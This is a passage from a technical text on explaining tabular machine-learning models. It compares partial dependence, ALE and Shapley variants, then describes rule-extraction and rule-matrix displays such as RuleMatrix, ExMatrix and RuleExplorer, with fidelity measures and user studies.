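The method gives two short flat lines for the four patients, whichever model is used. The low-BMI line runs from 90 to 110 and the high-BMI line from 150 to 170, so neither crosses 130. The plot clearly shows that the records contain no information about raising glucose while BMI stays the same. This is not visible in the ALE curve, which joins the two groups with a single step.

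Stratifying reduces extrapolation but doesn't eliminate it. A group can still contain a wide range of the correlated feature, and other features may be correlated too. In the simulation with the poor forest, the curve for the lowest quarter of x₁ fell slightly, although the true average slope there was about 0.25. Narrower groups help only if they contain enough rows.

Hooker and colleagues and Grömping both warn against cutting each ICE curve to the range supported by the data and averaging the remaining pieces. A different set of rows then contributes at each value, so the average again picks up the effects of correlated features. The cut curves are still useful if the analyst doesn't average them. Hooker and colleagues draw each curve solid where the combination of feature values is plausible, and Grömping marks each case's actual prediction on its curve.

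Another method, StratPD, estimates a feature's effect by grouping similar rows and comparing their recorded outcomes. As *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* explains, it uses no predictions from a fitted model. It can help a researcher study the data, but it would therefore give the same result for Models A, B and C.

### True to the model or true to the data

The choice of method depends on what an explanation should describe. Researchers disagree about this most sharply for Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. The Shapley calculation starts from the average score, reveals the features one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature brings. When only glucose is known, the calculation still needs values for BMI. The interventional version takes them from all patients, as partial dependence does, while the observational version takes them only from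 patients with the same glucose, as the marginal plot does.

Patient 3 scores 0.8, which is 0.35 above the average. The two versions divide this difference as follows.

| Model | Glucose, interventional | BMI, interventional | Glucose, observational | BMI, observational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| C | 0 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

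The observational version assigns half of the difference to glucose even in Model C, which doesn't use it. Defenders of this version accept this because knowing a patient's glucose helps predict Model C's score. The interventional version distinguishes the three models, but only by using patients who don't exist in the records.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that which version is right depends on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice as a source of controversy and computes both versions.

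The two sides often disagree more about which question to answer than about the facts. In the experiment where only x₁ influenced the outcome, the forest did respond to x₂ at points away from the data. A partial dependence curve that shows this response describes the forest correctly but misrepresents the process that produced the data. An auditor may need to know about the response because it could affect the score of a future patient with an unusual combination of features. A scientist studying the disease would want to exclude it.

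It also matters whether an off-data point is impossible or only unobserved. A loan applicant cannot be a retired child, but a patient can be slim and have high glucose even if this hospital has no record of one. Off-data queries are easiest to defend when an expert in the field has confirmed that such cases can occur.

### How far the curves can move

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, derive limits on how much these curves can change. If the model stays the same and the rows change, a point on the partial dependence curve moves by at most

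2 × B × d

where B is the largest score the model can give, ignoring its sign, and d is the share of cases that would have to change to turn one distribution of the other features into the other. In the first hospital, half of the patients have low BMI, and in the second, three quarters do, so d is 0.25. Model B's scores never exceed 0.8, which gives a limit of 0.4. Its curve at high glucose actually moves from 0.45 to 0.275, less than half as far.

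The marginal plot has a similar limit, but there d covers only cases with the feature value in question, and a small group can change a lot even when the dataset as a whole hardly does. For ALE, the limit depends on the model's steepest slope and increases along the feature's range, because errors in early intervals carry over into all later ones. This limit gives no guarantee for models with sudden jumps, such as decision trees.

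If the model changes but the rows stay the same, the partial dependence curve can move by as much as the largest gap between the old and new scores at any possible input, while the marginal plot can move by at most the largest gap within the region the data cover. Models A, B and C give every recorded patient the same score, so their marginal plots are identical.

Baniecki and colleagues tested how changing the data affects partial dependence and marginal plots, using neural networks for credit repayment, diabetes and a simulated task. On average, the partial dependence plots changed less than the marginal plots. Some changes to the diabetes data altered the curves drastically, so someone who controls the data can deliberately make a curve misleading.

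The researchers then damaged neural networks for six tasks by adding random noise to the weights, one layer after another, and repeated this 20 times. The partial dependence curves and marginal plots changed substantially, but in many cases the ALE curves changed much less. The researchers count this as a failure because an explanation should change when the model is damaged. The test covered only small neural networks and a version of ALE that uses the networks' exact slopes, so the result may not apply to tree models. It is still a reason not to treat a stable ALE curve as proof that the model has stayed the same.

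### Choosing by the question

A practical start is to plot the feature against those most correlated with it, then compute both a partial dependence curve and an ALE curve. If the two agree, as they did for the census data, either can be used. If they differ, the cause may be extrapolation, an interaction between correlated features, or intervals that are too wide. Individual curves with the actual predictions marked on them help to distinguish these causes.

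When the curves still differ, the analyst should choose the one that answers the question asked.

| Question | Method | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use this feature, and how would its average score change if every case had the same value? | Partial dependence, with ICE curves | Off-data cases must be possible, and the plot should show where they dominate |
| How does a small change affect the scores of cases like those in the data? | ALE | Each interval must be narrow and still contain enough rows |
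| How do scores differ between cases that have low and high values? | Marginal plot | The caption must say that other features differ too |
| Does the effect depend on a known, correlated feature? | Stratified partial dependence | Each curve must stop where its group has no data |
| How much does the feature add to what the other features already predict? | Retraining without the feature | The analyst needs the training data and the true outcomes |

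## Extracting rules from a classifier and displaying them as a matrix

Partial dependence and ALE curves show one or two features at a time. An analyst who wants to see how all the features combine into a label can train a simpler surrogate model to imitate the classifier and read that instead. This surrogate is often a list of rules such as "if glucose is above 176, label the patient positive". In *RuleMatrix*, Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018) extract such a list and display it as a matrix. They designed the method for experts in fields such as medicine and finance who know little about machine learning but have to work with its results.

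### From classifier to rule list

The method needs black-box access and a table of training cases, but not their true classes. Like TREPAN, it generates new cases and has the classifier label them.

1. Estimate the distribution of the data. For categorical features, the program counts how often each combination of values occurs. For continuous features, it places a small bell curve around each real case and averages the curves.
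2. Sample new cases from this distribution. In effect, the program picks a real case at random and adds random noise to its continuous values.
3. Submit the sampled cases to the classifier and record the labels.
4. Cut each continuous feature into intervals, because the next steps need conditions that are either true or false. The program uses the minimum description length principle, which accepts a cut only if it separates the labels well enough to justify the extra complexity.
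5. Collect candidate rules. An algorithm called FP-Growth finds the conditions that often occur together in the sampled cases.
6. Fit a rule list. The Scalable Bayesian Rule List algorithm selects and orders candidates so that the list predicts the classifier's labels. The user can set priors, which are preferences for shorter lists and simpler rules.
7. Filter the list by support, which is the number or share of cases to which a rule applies, and by confidence, which is the probability that the rule's label is the classifier's label.

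The sampled cases show how the classifier treats inputs that are missing from the table, and they provide enough material for step 6 when the table is small. The amount of noise in step 2 follows a standard rule of thumb. For a feature with standard deviation σ, in a table with n cases and c continuous features, the noise has the standard deviation

σ × ( n(c + 2) / 4 )^(−1/(c + 4))

For the four patients, this gives about 29 for glucose and 4.2 for BMI. The program adds the noise to each feature separately, so about 28% of the sampled patients would have one high value and one low value, the combinations on which Models A, B and C differ.

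If the hospital had instead recorded glucose and BMI only as "high" or "low", the program would treat both as categories and sample only combinations that occur in the table. However many cases it drew, each would have two high values or two low ones, and the three models would look identical. An analyst with categorical data should therefore add plausible missing combinations by hand.

### Why the order of the rules matters

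The list works from top to bottom. Each rule applies only to cases that meet none of the earlier rules' conditions, and a default rule at the end labels whatever is left. This list reproduces Model B's labels:

1. If BMI is low, label the patient negative.
2. If glucose is high, label the patient positive.
3. Otherwise, label the patient negative.

The second rule applies only to patients with both high glucose and high BMI, though read alone it seems to apply to every patient with high glucose. Swapping the first two rules would label every patient with high glucose positive and everyone else negative, as Model A does.

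Deleting a rule has a similar effect, because its cases move on to the rules below. RuleMatrix therefore keeps the rules that fail the filter in step 7 and collapses them into compact rows that the user can expand.

An ordered list needs no extra procedure for cases that match several rules, and Ming and colleagues note that its rules can be much shorter than mutually exclusive ones. But a reader has to remember the earlier rules to interpret a later one.

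### Fidelity depends on where it is measured

The fidelity of a rule list R to a classifier F is the share of cases to which both give the same label:

fidelity = (1/n) Σᵢ [ R(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ) ]

The bracket equals 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. Fidelity doesn't depend on the true classes, so a list can have perfect fidelity to a classifier that is often wrong.

A list with a single rule labels a patient positive if BMI is high and negative by default. The table gives its fidelity to the three models on different sets of cases.

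| Cases | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four recorded patients | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Patients sampled as in step 2 | 72% | 93% | 100% |
| Each high-low combination once | 50% | 75% | 100% |

The rule matches all three models on every recorded patient, even though Model A's label doesn't depend on BMI. Across the four combinations of high and low glucose and BMI, the rule gets Model A's label wrong whenever one is high and the other is low, and Model B's only when BMI is high and glucose is low. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the analyst also reports which cases it covers.

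The right set of cases depends on how people will use the list. If a hospital's future patients resemble the four in its records, the rule will predict the labels of any of the three models. But it would mislead a doctor who wants to know what Model A does with a slim patient who has high glucose. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) makes this choice explicit by defining fidelity on a stated "use set", and advises analysts to flag regions where the surrogate is unreliable.

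Functional equivalence is a stricter standard than agreement on a finite set of points, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the two. A surrogate is functionally equivalent to a model if it gives the same label as the model for every input in the relevant domain. Four queries can prove this for the BMI rule and Model C, but only because the analyst already knows that the label depends only on whether each value is high or low. With continuous features and an unknown model, no finite number of queries can rule out a disagreement between the tested points.

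A high percentage can also come from unbalanced labels. If a classifier labels 10% of patients positive, an empty list whose default is "negative" has 90% fidelity and explains nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated but each label kept its frequency. For the empty list it is also 90%, so kappa is zero. The empty list's balanced accuracy, the average of its fidelity for each class, is 50%. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also describes measuring fidelity for each rule or for cases similar to a given one. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets several requirements for a faithful surrogate, including a kappa of at least 0.8 and a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's scores.

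More than one rule list can have high fidelity, even on suitable cases. If two lists each agree with a two-class model on 95% of cases, they can disagree with each other on as many as 10%. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) measured such conflicts among surrogates trained on the outputs of neural networks, and found that even a high-fidelity surrogate could have a competing surrogate that gave conflicting predictions for up to 10% of individuals. An analyst can check for this by extracting several lists from different samples and marking the cases on which they differ.

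### The matrix

RuleMatrix gives each rule a row and each feature a column. For Model B's list and the four patients, a plain version looks like this:

| Rule | Glucose | BMI | Label | Patients reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 30 or below | negative | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | above 130 | | positive | 3 and 4 |
| Default | | | negative | none |

An empty cell means the rule places no condition on that feature. The real display replaces the text in the cells with small graphics. Each condition appears as a translucent gray box that covers the allowed interval on a small histogram of the feature. The histogram is darker inside the interval, so the reader can see how wide the interval is and how many cases fall within it. For categorical features, a small bar chart replaces the histogram.

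The columns are sorted from the most to the least important feature, based on how many cases the rule list separates using that feature. A bar under each feature's name shows how often the feature appears in the rules. At the end of each row, a colored number gives the most likely label and its probability.

To the left of the matrix, a diagram shows the cases as a stream flowing down the list of rules. At each rule, the cases that meet its conditions branch off, and the rest continue down. The width of a branch shows how many cases the rule applies to, and its colors show their classes. This helps the reader remember that a later rule applies only to cases that didn't match any earlier rule.

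Two marks on the right show two kinds of error. A number inside a circular arc gives the rule's fidelity, measured only on the cases that reach the rule. Next to it, a row of colored boxes shows what the original classifier predicted for these cases, with stripes marking the wrong predictions.

If a rule has high fidelity but many stripes, it describes the classifier well, but the classifier makes many mistakes on the data the rule covers. When fidelity is low and there are few stripes, the classifier is usually right, but the rule often fails to predict the classifier's output.

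The fidelity arc is green above 80%, yellow from 50% to 80%, and red below 50%. The printed number is more informative than the color, because these limits are generous for a problem with two classes. A green rule can disagree with the classifier in almost one case in five, and random guessing would already give a fidelity of about 50%.

The user can hover over a cell to read its condition as text, or click on it for a larger chart. They can also restrict the data to a group, such as patients over 32, or enter an invented case to see the classifier's prediction and the rule that applies.

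### How closely the lists matched

Ming and colleagues extracted rule lists from neural networks with one, two and four hidden layers, and from a support vector machine (SVM), another type of classifier that is hard to interpret. The table gives the average fidelity over ten runs, in percent.

| Dataset | Network, 1 layer | Network, 2 layers | Network, 4 layers | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 95.5 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 95.9 |
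| Wine | 93.1 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| Iris | 96.3 | 97.9 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Pima diabetes | 89.6 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 91.8 |
| Abalone | 88.5 | 88.6 | 86.8 | 90.1 |
| Bank marketing | 96.4 | 92.1 | 89.1 | 97.0 |
| Adult | 95.0 | 94.8 | 93.2 | 96.7 |

Average fidelity ranges from 86.8% to 97.9%. The number of layers made little difference on the breast cancer data, but on the bank marketing data fidelity fell from 96.4% with one layer to 89.1% with four. The abalone task has four classes, so 87% is harder to reach by chance than it would be with two. The table doesn't show how well a list with only a default rule would have done, so the figures for datasets with one dominant class are hard to judge.

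Higher fidelity usually requires a longer list. In a separate experiment, the researchers used networks with four hidden layers of 50 units each and varied the sampling rate, which is the number of sampled cases divided by the number of training cases. As they raised the rate from 0.25 to 8, fidelity on held-out data generally increased, but the number of rules rose sharply. They recommend starting at a rate of 1 and raising it until the fidelity is good enough or the list exceeds an acceptable length, such as 60 rules.

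*ReasonX* (2026) reports a similar conflict for decision trees. A surrogate tree with three levels of splits reached a fidelity of 0.921 to a boosted tree model on held-out data. A deeper tree could match the model more closely, but its rules would be more complex.

Extracting 40 rules from 7,000 sampled cases with 20 features took up to three minutes on an ordinary computer. Nearly all of that time went to the Bayesian fitting, since estimating the distribution and sampling took less than a second and FP-Growth less than ten seconds. With 200,000 cases and 14 features, fitting took about 30 minutes on a server. Ming and colleagues add that complex models may need hundreds of rules, and that rules are of little use when individual features, such as the pixels of an image, mean nothing to a reader.

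### Using the matrix to improve a diabetes model

The main case study uses records of 768 women of Pima heritage, 576 for training and 192 for testing. The features include glucose, BMI, age and a score for family history of diabetes. Ming and colleagues trained a small neural network ten times, with an average test accuracy of 72.4%. They extracted 22 rules from one of these networks, with an overall fidelity of 91%.

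The top rule labeled patients with glucose above 176 as diabetic, which agrees with medical knowledge. The next four labeled patients as not diabetic, with probabilities above 0.98. Because the conditions were aligned in columns, the researchers quickly saw that the network rarely predicted diabetes for patients under 32 with a BMI below 36.5.

They then looked for diabetic patients whom the network had labeled healthy, because this mistake can delay treatment. They removed the groups that, judging by the rules, seemed easy to classify, which left patients over 32 with glucose between 108 and 137. The network's accuracy for these 74 patients was 62%, compared with 79% for the whole training set. After they removed patients with a low BMI or a very strong family history, 62 patients remained, and accuracy fell to 56%. The striped boxes showed many missed cases of diabetes.

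The researchers added 31 training rows from this difficult group, equal to half the group's size, and retrained the network ten times. Average test accuracy rose from 72.4% to 75.5%, and the best network's accuracy rose from 74.0% to 78.6%.

The average gain of 3.1 percentage points amounts to about six of the 192 test patients. Of these patients, 134 were healthy, so labeling everyone negative would be right for 70%. The original network was right for only about five more patients than this baseline.

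Such a small gain on one split of the data is weak evidence. The standard error of an accuracy measured on 192 patients is about three percentage points, as large as the gain, although testing the old and new networks on the same patients removes some of this uncertainty. The figures for the best networks are even less reliable, because picking the highest of ten test results favors lucky ones. Ming and colleagues didn't try adding 31 randomly chosen rows, which would have shown whether the choice of patients mattered. They also don't report how many missed cases of diabetes the new networks caught, although catching them was the reason for the change.

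### Can people read the matrix?

Nine people aged 22 to 30 took part in a user study. Six were graduate students in computer science, and none had worked with surrogate models before. After a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes of free exploration, they used a matrix of 20 rules, each with one to three conditions, to answer questions about a diabetes network.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
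| Choose the text that describes a given rule | 16 of 18 |
| Decide which rule appears in the list | 18 of 18 |
| Find the rule that represents the model most reliably | 17 of 18 |
| Find the rule with the largest support | 17 of 18 |
| Find the rule under which the model is most likely to be wrong | 17 of 18 |
| Predict the model's label for a new case | 18 of 18 |
| Name the rule that applies to that case | 17 of 18 |

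The participants took an average of 14 minutes and 43 seconds for the whole set and got 120 of 126 answers right. Both mistakes in the first task came from misreading the written inequalities, such as reading "29 < x" as "x < 29". One participant had trouble understanding that all the conditions in a row must be true at the same time.

The scores show that people with technical training can learn to read the display quickly. The study had no comparison group using a text list, so it can't show that the matrix works better than one. It also included no doctors or other experts the tool is meant for. The researchers consider the display's readability tested only for lists of fewer than 60 rules and 20 features.

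Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, later ran the missing comparison with 338 people recruited online. Each participant saw the same 18 rules over eight features in one of four layouts. One was a text list, and the other three had a fixed column for each feature and showed the conditions as text, graphics or both. The rules came from diabetes data, but the researchers renamed the features after minerals because pilot participants had guessed the answers from their knowledge of diabetes.

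With the text list, participants took about 40 seconds on average to find the most common prediction for a given feature value, and each layout with columns reduced this by 18 to 19 seconds. When they had to find the most common value of a feature for a given prediction, the columns saved 7 to 11 seconds. Accuracy hardly changed with the layout.

Most of the improvement came from the alignment. In a matrix, a reader can find every condition on calcium by looking down one column, whereas in a text list the condition may come first in one rule and third in the next, so the reader has to search every line. Replacing the text in the aligned cells with graphics saved only about one more second on the first type of question and four on the second. An analyst without special software can therefore get much of the benefit from a spreadsheet with one column per feature, though it takes up more space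 than a list.

### Tables, trees and weights

Displays of this kind are older than RuleMatrix. *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams* (Mues, Huysmans and colleagues, 2004) redrew rules extracted from neural networks as tables and diagrams. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, which combine several features in one condition. People who solved problems with the tables were more accurate, faster and more confident, and found the tables easiest to use.

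This result supports a tabular layout but applies only partly to RuleMatrix. Each row of a decision table normally sets out a separate combination of conditions, so a reader can look up one row without considering the others. RuleMatrix displays an ordered list, where the reader must first rule out every row above. Ming and colleagues acknowledge that other studies disagree about whether tables are best.

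More recent studies suggest that the best format depends on the model and the task. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran a study with 340 people to test two kinds of surrogate for a small neural network, a decision tree and a linear model that showed a weight for each of six features. The weights helped more with predictions about wine quality, where the features act roughly linearly, and the tree helped more with predictions about whether mushrooms are edible, where the features don't act linearly. People could apply the tree's rules much better while looking at them than from memory. With either format, they found it harder to work out how to change a case to flip its label than to predict the label.

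People can also perform better with explanations they like less. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 participants preferred plain-language explanations to decision trees and took less time over them. But they made fewer mistakes in a row with the trees, perhaps because a tree helped them see why their previous decision had been wrong.

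The format can also change how people use the same model. *What do we even know about interpretability?* describes an experiment in which some participants saw a model as logical rules and others saw a logically equivalent version as a score to add up. People relied more on the score and made serious errors with it more often. When the researchers made the score look more complicated by using non-integer numbers, people behaved much as they did with the rules. An easy format may therefore encourage people to accept predictions they should question.

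Simplifying a format can also reduce its fidelity without making its predictions less accurate. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) takes equations that predict loan defaults and fraud and shortens them step by step into rules and scorecards. One equation with 42 features became a rule with seven. Some of the simplified rules still classified cases well after they had stopped ranking them as the original equation did. A surrogate's fidelity therefore needs to be measured separately from its accuracy on the true classes. Finance professionals and AI researchers preferred different formats, which is a reason to test a display on the people who will use it.

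### Newer ways to extract rules

Several recent methods address weaknesses in the RuleMatrix procedure, including long lists and rules that extend far beyond the data. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) begins with explanations of individual predictions, such as SHAP values, and finds sets of features that are often important together. For each such set and label, it draws the smallest box around the cases that share both. If the box also contains cases with other labels, a decision tree divides it into smaller ones. Finally, it selects a few boxes that together cover the cases.

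Each box has a lower and an upper limit for every feature it uses. A rule such as "glucose above 176" has no upper limit, so it also applies to glucose levels far higher than any in the data. Bounded rules avoid this problem but can leave new cases without a label, which fidelity on the covered cases does not measure. Müller and colleagues therefore also report the F1 score, which falls when rules miss cases. For a model of blood donation, two rules had a precision of 0.933 but an F1 score of 0.835.

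They tested the method on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets, and compared it with Anchors, which builds rules for individual cases. When both could use the same number of rules, the method had a higher average F1 score than Anchors on 13 of the datasets. When Anchors could use as many rules as it needed, it did better on eight datasets but used up to three times as many rules.

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm that starts with 100 rule sets, then combines and alters them over 200 generations, favoring those that match a neural network's labels. In some runs, the algorithm also favored sets with fewer conditions. On a heart disease dataset, this cut the average number of conditions from 132 to 7, while accuracy on ordinary test cases fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%.

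These figures measure accuracy on the true classes, which can conflict with fidelity. In one test, the researchers trained networks on breast cancer cases from the middle of the distribution and tested them on cases with extreme values. The networks classified 75.9% of these cases correctly and the rule sets 90.9%. The rule sets may be better classifiers there, but they must disagree with the networks on at least 15% of the cases. A hospital could reasonably use the rules, but they would mislead an auditor who relied on them to learn how the network treats unusual patients.

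Kodavanti and colleagues also extracted rules without real data, drawing each feature's values at random from its full range. Accuracy on ordinary test cases fell by between 0.7 and 7.5 percentage points. They suggest that the networks had learned unreliable boundaries where training cases were sparse, and that more of each rule set went to reproducing those boundaries. These rules might describe the networks' behavior better at points far from the data, but less well for real patients. RuleMatrix reduces the problem by sampling near real cases.

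*Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (2026) describes DEXiRE-EVO, another evolutionary method, which produces an ordered list of rules and measures the list's fidelity to the model by balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy suits bankruptcy prediction because a list that never predicted default could still agree with the model on most companies.

A language model can also do the querying. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model built surrogates of clinical prediction models using only a tool that returned their predictions. It took a median of 16 minutes and 12 tool calls. The surrogates differed from the clinical models by an average of 0.126 in log-odds, versus 0.186 for surrogates built by an analyst. For a predicted risk near one half, these gaps are about three and five percentage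 points. Because the comparison covers the whole score, it is stricter than checking whether the labels agree.

It makes sense to try a simple method first. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways to summarize random forests on 67 datasets and in 11 simulated settings, and none was best for every purpose. For classification, an ordinary decision tree trained on the forest's predictions was a useful alternative to the strongest method, and it needs only the forest's outputs. A more elaborate rule list is worth the effort if it has higher fidelity at the same length on the cases that matter to the user.

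## Displaying the rules of a large tree ensemble

A random forest or a boosted tree model already contains rules, so an analyst who has its trees can display those rules instead of new ones from a surrogate that imitates the model. However, there are often thousands of rules to display.

### From paths to rules

A decision tree tests each case, starting at the root, until the case reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Each path from root to leaf is a rule. Suppose a path tests whether glucose is above 110, then whether BMI is above 30, then whether glucose is above 130, and the answer is yes each time. The rule is "if glucose is above 130 and BMI is above 30, label the patient at risk". The test at 110 is redundant because the one at 130 is stricter. A feature's lower limit in a rule is the largest threshold among the path's "above" tests on that feature, and its upper limit is the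 smallest among the "at or below" tests.

Each case reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, so exactly one rule per tree applies to it. The order of the rules therefore does not matter, unlike in a RuleMatrix list. In a forest of 128 trees, 128 rules apply to each patient, and the forest averages their predictions or counts them as votes. In a boosted ensemble, each leaf holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers in the leaves a case reaches to get its score.

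Reading the rules requires white-box access. Different sets of trees can produce the same outputs, so queries can't show which rules a model contains, and an auditor limited to queries has to use a surrogate model. Rules read from the trees are the model's own, so if the analyst keeps all of them and combines them as the model does, they reproduce every score exactly, even for points unlike those in the data.

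### How many rules produce one label

A complete list of rules doesn't show how the rules combine. Model A is in effect a boosted ensemble of two trees with one test each. A display of its rules would include the BMI rule, even though BMI never changes the label.

Voting causes a similar problem. Suppose 21 trees each test a different feature and vote "at risk" if that feature is high. The forest has only 42 short rules, but any of 352,716 sets of 11 high features is enough for an "at risk" label. This forest has a simple description, "at least 11 of 21", but real forests rarely do, because their trees share features and use different thresholds.

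In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove that this difficulty is fundamental. For a single tree, a program can efficiently find the smallest number of features that must change to alter a label. For an ensemble of trees, the problem is NP-complete, so no efficient method solves every case under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. Checking whether a given set of features guarantees a label, whatever the values of the others, is also easy for one tree and hard for an ensemble.

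These problems remain hard even if every tree is very small, but several of them become tractable if there are only a few trees. A developer who wants an ensemble that people can analyze should therefore reduce the number of trees before reducing their size. The proofs concern the worst case, so a program may still find the answer for a particular forest.

### ExMatrix

Popolin Neto and Paulovich introduced ExMatrix, short for Explainable Matrix, in 2020. *ExMatrix Method*, also by them, provides a Python package that can display all the rules of a forest at once. *Random Forest interpretability* (Popolin Neto, 2022) describes the method in detail.

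In the global view, each rule is a row and each feature a column. A rectangle in the cell covers the interval that the rule allows, and its color shows the rule's label. If the rule doesn't use the feature, the cell is blank. These rectangles take up much less space than the histograms in RuleMatrix. When a rule has no upper limit on a feature, the rectangle may end at the largest value in the data.

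Extra columns show each rule's support and certainty. ExMatrix counts only the training cases with the rule's label when measuring support, which is the share of those cases that the rule applies to. Certainty is the proportion of each class at the leaf. The user can sort the columns by feature importance and the rows by support or certainty, with or without first grouping the rows by label.

Popolin Neto's main example is a forest trained on breast cancer data from 569 patients, with 30 features. It has 128 trees and 3,278 rules, and it misclassified only one test patient. The display of all the rules showed some patterns among those with high support. Filtering out the rules with low support made it clear that low values of the most important features went with benign tumors and high values with malignant ones.

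A second view explains one decision by showing only the rules that apply to the case, one per tree. A column shows the running total of votes from top to bottom, and a black line marks the point after which the remaining rules can't change the result. The line's position depends on how the user sorts the rules, so the rules above it are not necessarily more decisive than those below.

The third view shows small changes that could alter the decision. For each tree, the program finds the rule with a different label that the case could reach with the least total change:

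change = Σ (distance from the case's value to the rule's nearest limit) / (range of the feature in the training data)

The sum covers all features, and those already within the rule's limits add nothing. Suppose Patient 1 has glucose 90 and BMI 22, and a tree's only "at risk" rule requires glucose above 130 and BMI above 30. In the four hospital records, the range is 80 for glucose and 11 for BMI, so the change is 40/80 + 8/11, or about 1.23. If the tree tested only glucose, with the same threshold, the change would be 0.5.

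Popolin Neto illustrates this view with an invented bank manager and a real credit dataset. A forest of 32 trees with 1,273 rules predicts rejection for an applicant with a probability of 65%. The manager sees that only the rules predicting rejection use length of employment and tells the applicant, who has been in the job for less than a year, that this is the reason. Guided by the third view, the manager then lowers the amount from $1,207 to $867 and the number of payments from 24 to 15, and the forest predicts approval.

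The approval shows that short employment did not guarantee rejection, so the first explanation was incomplete. The manager also changed both values at once, although one change might have been enough. The analyst can't be sure that the view gives the smallest change for the whole forest, because each row concerns a single tree. A change that switches one tree's vote to approval may switch another's to rejection, so the analyst has to run the altered case through the full model.

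Thirteen people with a background in machine learning tested the three views on the breast cancer forest. Ten correctly answered the question about the global view, and ten correctly answered the one about the rules behind one decision. Of the two questions about small changes, eight people answered the first correctly and six the second. Each question offered three or four answers, so guessing would have produced about three or four correct responses per question. Popolin Neto suggests that the third view suits experts better, since it requires understanding how the trees vote.

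Screen height also limits the global view. Each rule needs at least one row of pixels, so a screen with 1,080 rows can show only about a third of the 3,278 rules at once. The views that explain a single decision scale better because they need only one row per tree.

### Why rare rules matter

The obvious way to show fewer rules is to remove those with low support, as in the breast cancer example. This helps readers see the model's general behavior but can hide its faults. For example, a mislabeled training case may produce a rule that applies only to that case, and this filter would remove it.

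Methods that select a small set of rules for high fidelity also usually drop rules that apply to very few cases. Dropping a rule that applies to one of 517 training cases lowers fidelity on the training set by at most 0.2 percentage points, so including another common rule instead adds more fidelity. A surrogate trained only on the model's outputs may never reproduce the rare rule.

Keeping every rare rule isn't practical either. Forests with deep trees contain many rules that apply to only a few cases, and each has just one vote. The analyst needs a way to find the rare rules worth investigating.

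### RuleExplorer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RuleExplorer*, address this by giving each rule an anomaly score. The program first turns the rule's conditions into numbers, such as the lower and upper limits for each feature. It then fits a logistic regression that predicts a rule's label from its conditions. If the regression gives the rule's actual label a probability p, the anomaly score is

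s = 1 − p

A rule that approves a loan under conditions that usually lead to rejection gets a high anomaly score. The score measures how unusual the combination of conditions and label is, so a rare rule can still score low. A high score doesn't prove that a rule is wrong, because logistic regression adds up the conditions separately, and a rule that reflects a real interaction between conditions may also look anomalous.

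The program next selects up to 80 rules to display, a limit based on screen space and the experts' preferences. It minimizes

(disagreement with the full model) − λ × (sum of the selected rules' anomaly scores)

The disagreement term is small when the selected rules give each case the model's label by a clear margin. The program raises λ to include more anomalous rules, as long as fidelity falls by no more than 1%. Finding an exact solution would take too long, so the program solves a simpler problem in which rules can be partly selected, then rounds the result.

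The program assigns each hidden rule to the most similar displayed rule, and a bar beside each row shows how many rules it represents. When the user selects some rows and zooms in, the program chooses new representatives from the rules those rows represent and keeps the selected rows in view. It builds this hierarchy as the user explores, so a bank manager can start from income and a trader from price changes.

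Clicking on a feature's name groups rules with the same label and similar conditions on that feature, and then on the features after it. This makes patterns such as "no previous default and high income leads to approval" easier to see.

Li and colleagues compared their selection with three other methods on 12 models, with a limit of 80 rules. RuleMatrix and HSR create surrogate rules, while node harvest selects rules from the forest and handles only two classes. The table shows the percent fidelity on held-out cases for five of the models.

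| Model | Rules in the model | RuleExplorer | RuleMatrix | HSR | Node harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card, forest | 7,085 | 95.4 | 95.0 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| Wine quality, forest | 28,116 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 74.8 | 51.8 |
| Abalone, boosted | 11,810 | 89.7 | 82.7 | 57.2 | – |
| Obesity, boosted | 30,458 | 94.7 | 83.9 | 72.3 | – |
| Dry beans, boosted | 52,455 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 83.7 | – |

RuleExplorer had the highest fidelity on 11 of the 12 models and tied with RuleMatrix on the other. Its lead over RuleMatrix was less than three percentage points on nine of them, so access to the trees often added little fidelity. Its rules also had the highest average anomaly score on ten models, but this is expected because the selection favors rules with high scores.

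### The credit and stock-trading cases

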